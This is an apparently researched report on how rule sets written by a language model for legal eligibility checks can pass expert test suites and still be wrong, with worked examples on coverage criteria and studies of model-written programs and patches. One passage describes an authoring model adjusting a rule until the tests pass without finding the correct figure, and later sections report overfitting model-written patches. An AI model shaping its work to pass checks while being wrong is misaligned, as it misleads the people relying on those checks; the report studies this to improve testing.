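# When rules written by a changing language model pass their tests and are still wrong

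## The question and the kind of system it concerns

Laws, insurance policies and contracts often contain conditions and exceptions that determine the outcome of a case, and programmers have tried for decades to write such texts as rules a computer can run. In 1986 Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program. Since 2020, governments in New Zealand, France and Germany have backed similar projects under the name "rules as code". People translate the texts in these projects, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now read a legal text and write the rules.

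One way to use that ability is to have a language model, the *authoring model*, read the source text and write executable rules. The developer stores one version of these rules as a *rule set*, and ordinary software applies it to each new case without calling the model again. A rule set goes into use only if it passes a *test gate*, which requires it to give the *expected answer*, usually set by a domain expert, on every case in a fixed test suite.

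The test suite contains only some of the cases the law covers. If the company behind the model that writes the rules changes it without telling anyone, the changed model may write wrong rules that still pass the tests. The makers of one such system raised this possibility in July 2026 and left it unresolved.

### How the Aethis system works

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe the Aethis Eligibility Module, which works out whether a person or a claim meets the conditions of a legal text. All three work for Aethis, which makes the module. Aethis is trying it out in a controlled UK immigration pilot, where it prepares evaluations for solicitors, who still make the decisions.

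A new rule set starts from legislation, government guidance and the notes that accompany official forms. The authoring model identifies which facts about an applicant matter and writes rules about them in a small purpose-built language. It also tags each rule with the passage that supports it, and separate software looks up the passage. A language model critiques each draft, and the authoring model revises it until the quality scores stabilise. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure internal consistency, not legal correctness, and they put more weight on the tests.

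Domain experts write those tests. Each case pairs a set of facts with an expected answer of eligible, ineligible or undetermined. Some cases are routine, and others deliberately test exceptions and overrides. When a draft gets a case wrong, the software reports which constraint and which branch of the rule produced the wrong answer, and the authoring model uses that report to try again. The experts' key cases carry over from version to version to catch rewrites that break something that used to work. People can also read the rules, but acceptance depends mainly on the automated tests.

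Accepted rules then go to an engine built on a solver, a program that finds an input satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exists. Take a clause that demands A but exempts anyone to whom B applies. Condition C cancels that exemption, and condition D lets an applicant through whatever else is true. The engine turns the clause into one formula:

(B and not C) or D or A

An applicant passes by meeting requirement A, by holding an exemption B that C has not revoked, or by qualifying for override D. Given the same facts and rule set, the engine always returns the same answer, in under a millisecond.

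Simpson and colleagues divide the whole process into three levels and guarantee only the last.

| Level | What happens | What can go wrong | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system finds the source text | A relevant section is missing | No |
| 2 | The authoring model formalises the text as rules | The rules misstate the text | No |
| 3 | The engine executes the rules | Nothing, if the rules are right | Yes |

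The guarantee is real, but it also means the engine applies wrong rules as consistently as correct ones. If the authoring model drops an exception at level 2, the engine will refuse every applicant who relies on that exception.

Published results also differ in whether they test the writing of rules or their execution. The Aethis engine scored 225 out of 225 on its makers' own benchmark, but it ran reference rules that no language model had written, so the score is evidence about execution. A second evaluation comes closer to testing how the rules are written. It used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems. The authoring pipeline wrote the rules, typically against only four to eight test cases per task, and the system got 900 of 949 held-out cases right. But a language model also extracted the facts of each case from the text, so the 49 errors mix misread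 facts with wrong rules, and we can't tell from them how many wrong rules passed their tests.

Like Aethis, the pipeline in *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn policy documents into machine-readable rules. It extracted 522 rules from the EU AI Act, the US health privacy rule and two other documents, or 427 after it merged duplicates. Its safeguards differ from a test gate. A second language model looks for defects in each rule, and an optional solver check looks for rules that require and forbid the same thing. The solver check is useful, but rules that don't contradict each other can still misstate the source text.

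### The argument about drift, and the question it leaves open

*Silent drift* is an unannounced change in a model's behaviour while its name stays the same. Simpson and colleagues saw the scores of several models change within weeks under the same names, but those models were judging cases directly, not writing rules. It is reasonable to infer that a model that writes rules drifts in the same way, but they did not measure this.

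They argue that the design limits the damage from changes in the model. A stored rule set stays the same when the model changes. Model drift can affect the rules only when someone has them rewritten, for example because the law has changed, and the new rule set must then pass the experts' tests. Changes in the authoring model that alter the meaning of the rules should therefore cause test failures before they affect any applicant.

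That follows only for changes that a test happens to cover, as the same passage (section 9.4) concedes. It lists as an open question for follow-up whether drift can produce "silent incorrect rules that pass the SME [subject matter expert] test suite by coincidence".

In this report, a rule set is wrong if it gives the wrong answer for at least one possible set of facts, and it is a *false pass* if it is wrong but passes every test. A false pass is logically possible whenever the test suite leaves out a possible case, because changing a correct rule set's answer on that case alone would make it wrong without causing any test to fail.

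This can happen with an ordinary rule. Suppose the authoring model omits the revocation C from the clause above and writes "B or D or A". Four yes-or-no facts allow 16 combinations, and the wrong formula agrees with the right one on 15 of them. It fails only for an applicant whose exemption has lapsed under C and who has neither A nor D. A test suite could cover the other 15 combinations and still miss the error.

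A test suite that covered every combination of facts would eliminate false passes, but it soon becomes impractical to write. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations, and amounts and dates allow far more. It is still an open question how often false passes happen with the suites people write, and whether silent drift makes them more frequent.

### What "by coincidence" can mean

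The phrase in the Aethis paper covers at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

**The rule is wrong only on cases that nobody tested.** This is the plainest way for a rule to pass its tests and still be wrong. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) gives an early example with decision tables, which are grids that list which combination of conditions leads to which action. The example has four yes-or-no conditions. One table takes the action when conditions 1 and 3 have the same value, and the other when conditions 2 and 4 do. The tables depend on different conditions, but they agree on all eight inputs of a test set. That set was thorough enough to expose every small change of a standard kind that could be made to the first table. Working through the remaining eight inputs shows that the tables disagree on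 every one, so a rule that passes this test set can be wrong on half of all possible inputs.

**The rule gives the right answer on a tested case for the wrong reason.** The formula without C correctly returns "eligible" for an applicant who has a revoked exemption and also qualifies for the override D. But it would have accepted this applicant even without D, because of the revoked exemption. The case therefore doesn't test whether the formula handles revocation correctly, although it appears to.

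Hierons's *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis* describes a utility company that gives 20% off electricity to customers who buy at least a certain amount of water. A tester sensibly checks the boundary with a customer who buys exactly that amount of water and no electricity. If the program sets the threshold too high, this customer doesn't get the discount. The bill is still correct because the electricity charge is zero either way, so the test misses the error no matter how far the threshold has moved.

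A test gate that compares only answers cannot detect when rules reach the right answer through the wrong logic. The Aethis engine returns the exact logical path behind each determination, so a reviewer could check it. But the test cases, as Simpson and colleagues describe them, specify an expected outcome and no expected path.

**The authoring model revised the rule until it passed.** Suppose a benefit has a savings limit of £16,000, and the test suite contains an eligible applicant with £10,000 and an ineligible one with £17,000. A first draft with a limit of £20,000 fails the second case. The authoring model can see from the failure report that £17,000 should be too much, and any limit from £10,000 up to just under £17,000 would pass both tests (assuming that savings exactly at the limit still qualify). The model may go back to the text and find the right figure, or it may adjust the rule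 until the tests pass. If it adjusts the rule this way and gets the limit wrong, "coincidence" is a poor word for the pass, because the tests shaped the rule. A pass on the fifth attempt is also weaker evidence than a pass on the first, because by then the test cases have become part of the model's instructions.

It is hard to judge from outside how much this matters at Aethis, because Simpson and colleagues do not disclose how many rounds of revision the system allows or how it steers the feedback. They clearly know the hazard, because on six of the nine LegalBench tasks they tuned the system's hints on one half of the cases, froze the hints, and then ran the other half once. However, their account of the gate for real deployments does not mention holding back cases in this way.

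### The older term "coincidental correctness"

Software testers have used a very similar phrase for more than forty years, in a narrower sense. *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology* (Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983) reprinted an early definition by Lee White, Edward Cohen and Steven Zeil, in which a test input follows the wrong path through a program but the output happens to be the same as on the right path. *An Analysis of Test Data Selection Criteria Using the RELAY Model* (Richardson and Thompson, 1987) gave a more general definition, in which a statement containing a fault runs and nobody detects an error.

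A test exposes a fault only if it reaches the faulty code, the fault then produces a wrong intermediate value, and that value carries through to the output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that should return the middle of three numbers but at one point picks the second number instead of the first. On the input 3, 3, 5, the faulty line runs, but the output is still correct because the first two numbers are equal. On 2, 1, 3, the program returns 1 instead of 2, and the test fails.

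In a study of 395 real defects in Java programs, tests in which the fault produced a wrong intermediate value but the output was still right outnumbered failing tests by about 38 to 1. A single test can therefore miss a fault very easily, but these figures do not show how often a whole test suite does.

Coincidental correctness is a property of one run of one test, while a false pass is a property of a rule set and its entire test suite. Either can occur without the other. In the middle-number program, one test is coincidentally correct but another catches the fault, so there is no false pass. Conversely, if an authoring model leaves out an exception, there is no faulty statement for any test to run, and the rule set can still pass every test. The paper that Chandrasekaran and colleagues reprinted treats this omission as a separate limit on testing, and notes that tests designed around a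 program's existing paths cannot systematically reveal a missing path. Omission may be the more worrying case for rules drawn from legislation, which depends heavily on exceptions.

Richardson and Thompson point out that a program can differ from the version its tester had in mind and still be correct, as long as it gives the right output on every input. Likewise, a rule set that departs from the wording of a statute but gives the right answer for every possible applicant is not a false pass.

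### Two ways to count false passes

The *miss rate* is the share of wrong rule sets that pass the gate. If 20 of 100 candidate rule sets are wrong and 2 of those 20 pass, the miss rate is 10%. The *false-pass share* is the share of accepted rule sets that are wrong. If all 80 correct candidates also pass, 2 of the 82 accepted rule sets are wrong, so the false-pass share is about 2.4%.

Silent drift could raise either the miss rate or the false-pass share. Suppose a changed authoring model writes 40 wrong rule sets per hundred instead of 20, with the same kinds of errors as before. The gate still misses 10% of them, but now 4 of the 64 accepted rule sets are wrong, a false-pass share of just over 6%. The changed model might also make new kinds of errors that the experts never thought to test for, which would raise the miss rate. The operator would see more test failures in the first case,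 a hint that something had changed, but might see no increase in the second.

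## Checking which wrong rules a test suite can miss

A test gate can only catch errors that show up in its test cases, so its miss rate depends heavily on how people choose those cases. Software testers judge that choice with *coverage criteria*, which specify what a suite must contain. One criterion, for example, requires the tests to run every line of the program. Every practical criterion still lets some wrong rules pass. It is easiest to see which ones with a small rule, because it has few enough cases to check by hand.

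### Two wrong rules that pass

For their benchmark, Simpson and colleagues wrote an imaginary Spacecraft Crew Certification Act in the style of a UK statute. Under its flight-readiness requirement, a crew member needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Veterans with at least 1,000 hours are exempt whatever their age or mission. A person therefore qualifies with:

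(500+ hours and licence) or (60+ and non-orbital) or (1,000+ hours)

Only three bands of hours matter here: under 500, 500 to 999, and 1,000 or more. Combining these with three yes-or-no facts (licence, aged 60 or over, orbital mission) gives 24 kinds of case. The correct rule accepts 15 and refuses 9.

Two wrong versions of the rule serve as examples. *Rule A* exempts veterans only if they are 60 or over. Language models have made this mistake when judging applicants directly. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence on all three runs. Rule A is therefore a plausible but undocumented mistake for a model that writes rules. It gives the wrong answer for veterans under 60 without a licence on either type of mission, which makes 2 of the 24 kinds of case.

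*Rule B* leaves out the orbital limit and exempts everyone aged 60 or over. It is wrong in 3 of the 24 kinds of case. All three involve people aged 60 or over on orbital missions who have either fewer than 500 hours (with or without a licence) or 500 to 999 hours and no licence.

Here are seven possible tests, with the answers that each wrong rule gives.

| Test | Hours | Licence | 60 or over | Orbital | Expected | Rule A | Rule B |
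|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 500 | yes | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | 500–999 | yes | no | no | accept | accept | accept |
| 3 | 500–999 | no | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | 500–999 | no | yes | no | accept | accept | accept |
| 5 | 500–999 | no | yes | yes | refuse | refuse | accept (wrong) |
| 6 | 1,000+ | no | yes | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| 7 | 1,000+ | no | no | no | accept | refuse (wrong) | accept |

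Tests 1 to 6 look like a careful suite. Each test after the first differs from the previous one in a single fact, and the expected answer changes each time. The tests show that each of the rule's five conditions (500 hours, licence, age, type of mission, 1,000 hours) can change the outcome by itself. This property is called *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), and the aviation standard DO-178C requires it for the most critical airborne software.

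Rule A passes all six tests. The only veteran in the tests is over 60, so the suite never checks whether a younger veteran gets in.

Rule B fails test 5. But suppose the tester had no correct rule and measured coverage on the rule the model wrote. Rule B has only four conditions, because it leaves out the type of mission. Tests 1 to 4 and test 7 show that each of the four conditions can change the outcome, so they fully satisfy MC/DC. Rule B passes all five tests, none of which involves an orbital mission.

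The difference arises because coverage prompts tests only for conditions in the rule it is measured on. To catch a condition that the model left out, the tester has to measure coverage on a *reference rule*, a version that the tester treats as correct. Any suite that meets MC/DC on the correct crew rule must include someone aged 60 or over whose only obstacle is an orbital mission, and rule B will wrongly accept that person. Conditions that the model added, such as rule A's age limit for veterans, are missing from the reference rule, so finding them requires coverage of the model's rule. A test gate therefore needs both measurements, and a gate without a reference rule is weakest against omissions.

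Even both together are not a guarantee, because the result can depend on how the model lays out its rule. Suppose it writes rule A as three separate routes:

(500+ hours and licence) or (60+ and non-orbital) or (60+ and 1,000+ hours)

The age condition appears twice. If the tester treats each appearance as a separate condition, the second one needs a test in which being under 60 is all that keeps a veteran out. The expert's expected answer for that veteran is "accept", so rule A fails. But the model could also write the same rule more compactly:

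(500+ hours and licence) or (60+ and (non-orbital or 1,000+ hours))

The age condition now appears once, and tests 1 to 6 meet MC/DC on this version too. So the suite has full coverage of both the correct rule and the model's rule, but rule A still passes. It is safer to expand an authored rule into separate routes before measuring coverage, and to count every appearance of a condition.

### What each criterion guarantees

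The next table applies the main criteria to the correct crew rule, written as a single formula. For each criterion, it shows the smallest suite that qualifies and whether every qualifying suite must catch rules A and B.

| Criterion | Smallest suite | Must catch A? | Must catch B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line runs | 1 | No | No |
| Every branch goes both ways | 2 | No | No |
| MC/DC | 6 | No | Yes |
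| Both sides of every threshold | 5 | No | No |
| Every pair of values | 6 | No | No |
| Every three-way combination | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Every kind of case | 24 | Yes | Yes |

**Line and branch coverage.** Line coverage requires only that every line run, so any single test is enough when the formula is on one line. Branch coverage requires every decision to go both ways, so one acceptance and one refusal are enough. Tests 1 and 2 meet that requirement, and a rule that accepted everyone with 500 hours would pass them. If a programmer split the formula into several "if" statements, both criteria would require more tests, although the rule's meaning would be the same. Neither criterion checks much about a rule written as one logical formula.

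**MC/DC.** *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) describes MC/DC as a compromise between branch coverage, which can miss errors inside individual conditions, and testing every combination of *n* yes-or-no conditions, which takes 2ⁿ tests. MC/DC can usually be met with *n* + 1 tests, or six for the five conditions here.

To find those tests, Kuhn (1998), in *Fault Classes and Error Detection in Specification Based Testing*, used a calculation called the *boolean difference*. The tester works out the rule's answer with a condition set to true and again with it set to false. The condition matters wherever the two answers differ:

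difference for condition x = (rule with x true) XOR (rule with x false)

"XOR" means that exactly one of the two is true. For the orbital condition, the answers differ when a person is 60 or over, has fewer than 1,000 hours, and does not have both 500 hours and a licence. These are exactly the three kinds of case that rule B gets wrong on orbital missions.

MC/DC still leaves the tester some choice of cases, and whether a wrong rule passes can depend on that choice. Any one of three pairs of cases would show that the 1,000-hour condition matters. In each pair, an unlicensed applicant moves from the middle band of hours to the top one. The applicant can be under 60 on a non-orbital mission, under 60 on an orbital mission, or over 60 on an orbital mission. Only the last pair, used in tests 5 and 6, fails to catch rule A. If test 7 replaces test 6, the suite still has six tests and still meets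 MC/DC, but it catches both A and B.

MC/DC also has several versions. The strictest, *unique-cause*, changes one condition and holds all the others fixed. That is impossible when a condition appears twice in a rule, because both appearances change together. *Masking* MC/DC allows other conditions to change as long as they don't affect the outcome. Kuhn also describes a weak form that treats conditions that always change together as a single condition. Under that form, tests 1 to 6 give full coverage of rule A in either layout but don't detect the mistake. Anyone who uses a coverage report as a test gate therefore needs to know which version the tool measures.

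**Boundary values.** The bands of hours in the table of tests assume that the model put the thresholds in the right place. If a suite tests veterans only at 1,200 hours and everyone else at or below 750, a rule with a threshold of 900 passes as well as one with a threshold of 1,000. Boundary testing uses values on either side of the threshold, here 999 and 1,000. If the authored rule has a single cut-off there and nothing else decides the outcome, passing both tests shows that the cut-off is exactly 1,000.

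The second "if" is easy to overlook. An applicant with exactly 1,000 hours and a licence qualifies through the first route, so that case doesn't test the veterans' threshold. Hierons's example of the customer who bought no electricity has the same problem.

Language models sometimes go wrong exactly at a threshold. In one of Simpson and colleagues' insurance cases, an override applied to projects worth £500 million or more. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected the claim at £500 million but accepted an identical one at £800 million. By April it got both right. The team then added cases at and around the £100 million and £500 million thresholds, and Claude Opus 4.7 got one at £499 million wrong. These models were also judging cases, not writing rules, but a rule that says "more than" where the policy says "at least" would also fail exactly at the threshold.

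**Combinations of values.** Another approach ignores the logic of the rule and looks only at the facts. *t-way coverage* requires every combination of values for any *t* facts to appear in at least one test. With *t* = 2, every pair must appear. These six tests manage that for the crew rule:

| Hours | Licence | 60 or over | Orbital | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 500 | no | no | yes | refuse |
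| under 500 | yes | yes | no | accept |
| 500–999 | no | no | no | refuse |
| 500–999 | yes | yes | yes | accept |
| 1,000+ | no | yes | yes | accept |
| 1,000+ | yes | no | no | accept |

Rules A and B both pass all six tests. Rule A is wrong only when three facts are true together (1,000 hours, no licence, under 60), and pairwise coverage doesn't require any particular three facts to appear together in one test.

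Full three-way coverage takes 12 tests, and any suite that has it catches both rule A and rule B. In each of the lowest and highest bands of hours, one such suite tests the four cases in which none or two of the three yes-or-no facts are true. In the middle band, it tests the four cases in which one or all three are true. The highest band then includes an unlicensed veteran under 60, which exposes rule A, and the lowest band includes someone over 60 on an orbital mission, which exposes rule B.

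This method is useful for a test gate because it requires only a list of the facts with their possible values and an expert to supply the expected answers. The tester doesn't need a reference rule or the model's rule. The number of tests also grows slowly as facts are added. For twenty yes-or-no facts, a few dozen tests can cover every three-way combination.

But the 12 tests can still miss a mistake that depends on four facts. For example, a rule might lift the orbital limit for anyone with 500 hours. That rule is wrong only for a person aged 60 or over with 500 to 999 hours and no licence, on an orbital mission. The 12 tests leave that case out, so the wrong rule passes. The original suite of six, which was built from the logic of the rule, includes the case as test 5 and catches the error.

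### Which faults a suite must catch

Six tests check only six of the 24 kinds of case. A rule that passes them all could answer the other 18 in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways, and only one of these is correct. Most of the wrong rules are unlike anything a person or a model would write, so research on testing logical rules concentrates on mistakes that are likely to occur.

Kuhn, who worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared several such mistakes by working out which inputs reveal them. Suppose the correct rule is "(p and q) or r". Writing r in place of q gives a wrong result only when p and q are true and r is false. Writing "not q" in place of q gives a wrong result whenever p is true and r is false. Writing "not (p and q)" in place of "p and q" gives a wrong result whenever r is false.

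Each of these sets of inputs contains the one before it, so a test that catches the wrong fact in place of q will also catch a reversed q and a reversed expression. Kuhn proved that this ordering holds generally for rules written as a list of alternative routes. He used it to explain why testers in earlier experiments had caught every reversed expression but fewer reversed facts, and fewer still of the substitutions. The practical advice is to design tests for the mistakes that are hardest to reveal, because those tests will also catch the easier ones.

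Kuhn thought that missing conditions deserved priority. They were common in practice. In 1990, Brian Marick found that about half of the faults in bug reports posted to Usenet, an early internet discussion system, were omissions. Human programmers made those mistakes, and it isn't clear that language models make the same mix. Still, the advice suits legislation, which has many exceptions.

It is not enough by itself, though. Tests 1 to 6 catch every version of the crew rule that drops any one of the five conditions, but rule A still passes because its mistake is an addition. *An extended fault class hierarchy for specification-based testing* (Lau and Yu, 2005) later extended the comparison to mistakes in individual facts, operators, whole routes and larger expressions. *Comparison of Fault Classes in Specification-Based Testing* (Okun, Black and Yesha) proved that Kuhn's ordering also applies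 to rules that are not written as a list of alternative routes, which matters here because an authoring model may nest one exception inside another.

Some test strategies are designed to catch additions as well. One, MUMCUT, tests people who qualify through only one route and varies the facts that the route doesn't mention. For the veterans' exemption, that means testing people both over and under 60, as tests 6 and 7 do, so Rule A could not pass. *Fault Based Techniques for Testing Boolean Expressions* (2012), a survey of these strategies, reports that MUMCUT catches everything an older strategy caught, with a much smaller suite. The Elmendorf method did best across all types of fault in the survey's comparison but needed many tests.

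All of these guarantees concern one mistake at a time. A suite that catches simple mistakes can still miss complicated ones, as the two decision tables of Budd and colleagues show. Testers usually assume that such a suite will catch most complicated mistakes, and Kuhn cites some experimental support for this.

### How well coverage predicts what tests find

A study of ordinary software gives another reason to be cautious about coverage scores. In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) examined eleven open-source Java projects with a total of 51,382 branch outcomes. For each outcome that the existing tests covered, they forced the program to take the opposite branch and reran the relevant tests. In 18% of cases, no test failed.

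That figure overstates the problem somewhat. When the researchers examined 22 of these outcomes, about a third of the changes had no effect on the program's results, so there was nothing for a test to catch. Half of the 22 needed a new test input rather than a stricter check of the output. New inputs are more relevant to a test gate, since every test already checks the final answer. The undetected changes were also a useful warning sign, because code that depended on those branches was 12 to 55 percentage points more likely, depending on the project, to contain a separate fault that the tests missed.

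Rahman and colleagues give a small example that closely resembles the crew rule. A program decides whether two intervals touch without overlapping. Its original test uses one pair that touches and one that overlaps, and it misses two possible changes to the logic. Adding a pair that is well apart catches both changes without covering any new branches. Similarly, replacing test 6 with test 7 improves the suite without changing its coverage score.

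Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, asked whether coverage predicts if tests written by language models will find real bugs. They collected more than 100,000 tests from 11 models for 318 Java methods, each with a faulty and a repaired version. Whether coverage predicted bug discovery depended on which version the model had seen.

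When the models wrote tests from the repaired code, the models whose tests covered more branches also tended to find more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models (1 would be perfect). Among the suites written by any single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models worked from the faulty code, the correlation between branch coverage and bugs found was weak however the researchers measured it.

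One reason is that a model may mistake the fault for intended behaviour. In one case, the faulty code treated identical text as different when it was stored in two formats, and the model wrote a test requiring that result. Experts who take expected answers from the law avoid this mistake, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a gate like the one at Aethis. Still, it suggests that a high score measured on a rule that may be wrong is poor evidence that the rule is right. Coverage is more useful for finding the next test to write than for grading the suite.

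### A gap above the highest tested age

Simpson and colleagues' benchmark also includes a test suite for a real legal requirement. Applicants for British citizenship normally have to pass the Life in the UK test. In the benchmark's version of the rule, an applicant meets the requirement by passing the test, being under 18 or at least 65, having a medical exemption, or being excused at officials' discretion.

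The suite tests ages 15, 17, 18, 30, 64, 65 and 70 with every combination of the three yes-or-no facts, which makes 56 cases. It seems hard to improve on because it covers both sides of each age threshold and every combination of the values its designers chose.

Suppose a model wrote a rule that exempted only people aged 65 to 74. The rule would pass all 56 cases, because the highest age in the suite is 70. In use, it would refuse every applicant aged 75 or over who relied on the age exemption.

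The suite also tests less than its size suggests. In 49 of the 56 cases, the applicant has passed the test, has a medical exemption or has benefited from discretion, so age makes no difference. The other seven depend on age, but only two of them, at 65 and 70, check that older people are exempt. A rule that accepted everyone would get 53 of the 56 cases right.

Boundary tests normally check the thresholds in the source text, but the limit of 74 appears only in the model's rule. A tester who measured MC/DC on that rule would find the extra condition and need a case in which being over 74 changes the result. An expert would then mark a 75-year-old as eligible, and the rule would fail. Testers can guard against such errors by listing every number in an authored rule and testing both sides of it, whether or not the number appears in the law. Adding a 100-year-old applicant who relies on age alone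 to the standard suite would also expose any upper limit below 100.

### The right status under the wrong provision

A date can hide an error in the same way an age can, as happened in a rule written by a language model. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examines the Korean law that decides which companies count as small or medium-sized enterprises. When the size limits changed in 2015, a transitional provision let companies that had the status under the old rules keep it until 31 March 2018, even if they were too big under the new ones. A separate, permanent provision gives companies that outgrow the limits a three-year grace period.

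Bae had language models write executable rules from different selections of the law, and compared the results with the status that companies had reported. One selection contained the current law but not the transitional provision. The model also received a list of the facts available about each company, including whether it had held the status before 2015. It used that fact to start the ordinary three-year grace period. Through the 2017 financial year, this gave the same results as the transitional provision.

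From 2018 the two provisions lead to different results, at least on one reading of the law. Under the transitional provision, the companies it protects do not count as small or medium-sized for the grace period. Bae takes this to mean that they can never use the grace period, even after the protection ends. A practising lawyer who reviewed the study agreed, and most of the companies' own reports fit that reading, but no court or ministry appears to have settled the point. On the other reading, the companies can use the grace period, but only after the protection ends.

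Nobody put this rule through a test gate, so it is not a recorded false pass. But it could have passed a suite of company reports from the 2015 to 2017 financial years, since its answers for those years matched the ones the transitional provision required. To catch the error, a tester would need cases from after 31 March 2018 involving companies that had outgrown the new limits. An expert would first have to choose between the two readings to set the expected answers for those cases.

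## How often model-written programs pass their tests and are still wrong

Most of the wrong rules in the last section were invented to show what a test suite can miss. We need experiments to find out how often a language model writes something wrong that passes, and the most useful ones concern ordinary software. Researchers take model-written programs that passed a fixed set of tests and check them far more thoroughly.

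### A 200-case gate and a million further cases

The closest match to a test gate is a repeat of a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. They were testing *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program independently, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if different versions fail on different inputs, but Knight and Leveson found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain.

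Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They used five agent systems with 23 models between them and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

The program decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible threat. It takes a set of radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions, combines the results with "and" and "or" according to a table of settings, and returns a yes or no. In this way, it resembles an eligibility rule more than most software does.

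Each agent received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a ready-made routine for comparing numbers. To pass, its program had to get all 200 random cases right. The expected answers came from a reference program that the researchers had written and checked with 82 separate tests. They compared 241 output bits for every case, including intermediate results, so this test was stricter than checking only the final decision.

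The gate accepted 48 programs. It rejected 21 attempts, of which 12 produced no program, 5 produced a program that crashed and 4 produced one that gave wrong output. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 accepted programs on a million new random cases.

| Failures in a million cases | Accepted programs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 10 to 99 | 2 |
| 100 to 999 | 18 |
| 10,469 | 1 |

Of the 48 accepted programs, 21 were wrong, a false-pass share of 44%. Of the 25 programs that ran and gave wrong answers, the gate caught 4 and missed 21, a miss rate of 84%. Counting the five crashes as wrong programs lowers the miss rate to 70%. The true rates could be higher, because some of the 27 clean programs may fail on cases that weren't sampled.

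A miss rate of 84% is roughly what to expect from a test with 200 random cases. A program that fails on 400 cases in a million is wrong about once in 2,500 cases, so 200 cases will usually miss the error. The full calculation is in the next section. Even the worst program, which was wrong about once in 96 cases, passed the test.

A high pass rate at the gate did not mean that an agent system's accepted programs were right. All six programs from Cursor passed, yet at least one of them failed later. Only 11 of the 15 programs from OpenAI's Codex passed, but none of those 11 failed on any of the million cases.

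### One mistake in sixteen programs

Two of the 15 conditions caused most of the failures. Both involve checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead calculated the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three.

For a triangle with no angle over 90 degrees, the smallest circle containing the three points is the circumcircle, which passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the circumcircle is much larger. For example, a circle of radius 1 contains the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 5.05. If the radius limit is 2, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly rejects them.

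The mistake turned up in all three programming languages and in several agent systems. To measure how far the programs failed together, Ron and colleagues used the same calculation as Knight and Leveson. They took each program's own failure rate, assumed that the programs failed independently, and worked out how many cases should defeat two or more of them:

expected joint failures = 1,000,000 × (1 − chance that none fails − chance that exactly one fails)

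The formula gives about 115 cases. The actual number was 429, which is 29 standard deviations higher. Among the Rust programs alone, chance would produce about 5 joint failures, and there were 419.

The faulty programs were even more alike than the total suggests, because most of them made the same mistake. The researchers compared the failures of every pair of programs. In 210 pairs both programs failed at least once, and in 121 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases. For the counts to come out this way, 16 of the 21 faulty programs must have failed on an identical set of cases. The figures for each language indicate that this set contained 419 cases.

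If the specification had spelled out how to find the right circle, perhaps only 5 of the 48 accepted programs would have been wrong, or about 10% instead of 44%. One hard passage in a source text can account for most of the false passes in a batch of programs, and a badly drafted clause in a statute could easily have the same effect.

Some of the rarer mistakes have closer parallels in law. The specification let programmers measure an angle in either of two ways. The two are mathematically equivalent but give different answers near the threshold when the program compares numbers with the required tolerance. In three other conditions, programs didn't check whether the condition applied, much as an authoring model might leave out an exception in a statute.

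Ron and colleagues then tested whether voting would help despite the shared mistake. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three accepted programs and took the majority answer in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Much of that gain came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without that program, single programs average about 173 failures, so voting helps less. No group failed on more than 419 cases, the size of the identical set. When two of the three programs had the circle mistake, they outvoted the one that was right. The section on independently written rules returns to this problem.

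The experiment covers one specification, with one attempt per combination of model and language, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs. The specification has been public since the 1980s, so the models' training data may include discussions of it. Newer models have replaced many of those in the study and might well get the circle right.

### Bug fixes that pass and are wrong

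Researchers who study automatic bug fixing knew about false passes long before language models could program. Early repair tools repeatedly changed a faulty program until it passed its tests. In 2015, Qi and colleagues examined *patches* (changes to the code) from these tools and, according to *ComPass* (2026), found that most of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the tests, and *overfitting* if it is plausible but incorrect.

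Sometimes the testing software was also at fault. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, describe a setup in which a patched PHP interpreter helped to judge its own tests. They also cite another 2015 study, by Smith and colleagues, which checked repairs against a second, independently written set of tests. It found overfitting in patches by novice human programmers as well as in automated repairs.

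In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) cite two earlier studies of patches written by language models. In one, 12.75% of all the patches passed their tests but were wrong. In the other, 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. Martinez and Franch complain that papers aimed at AI researchers seldom mention this problem.

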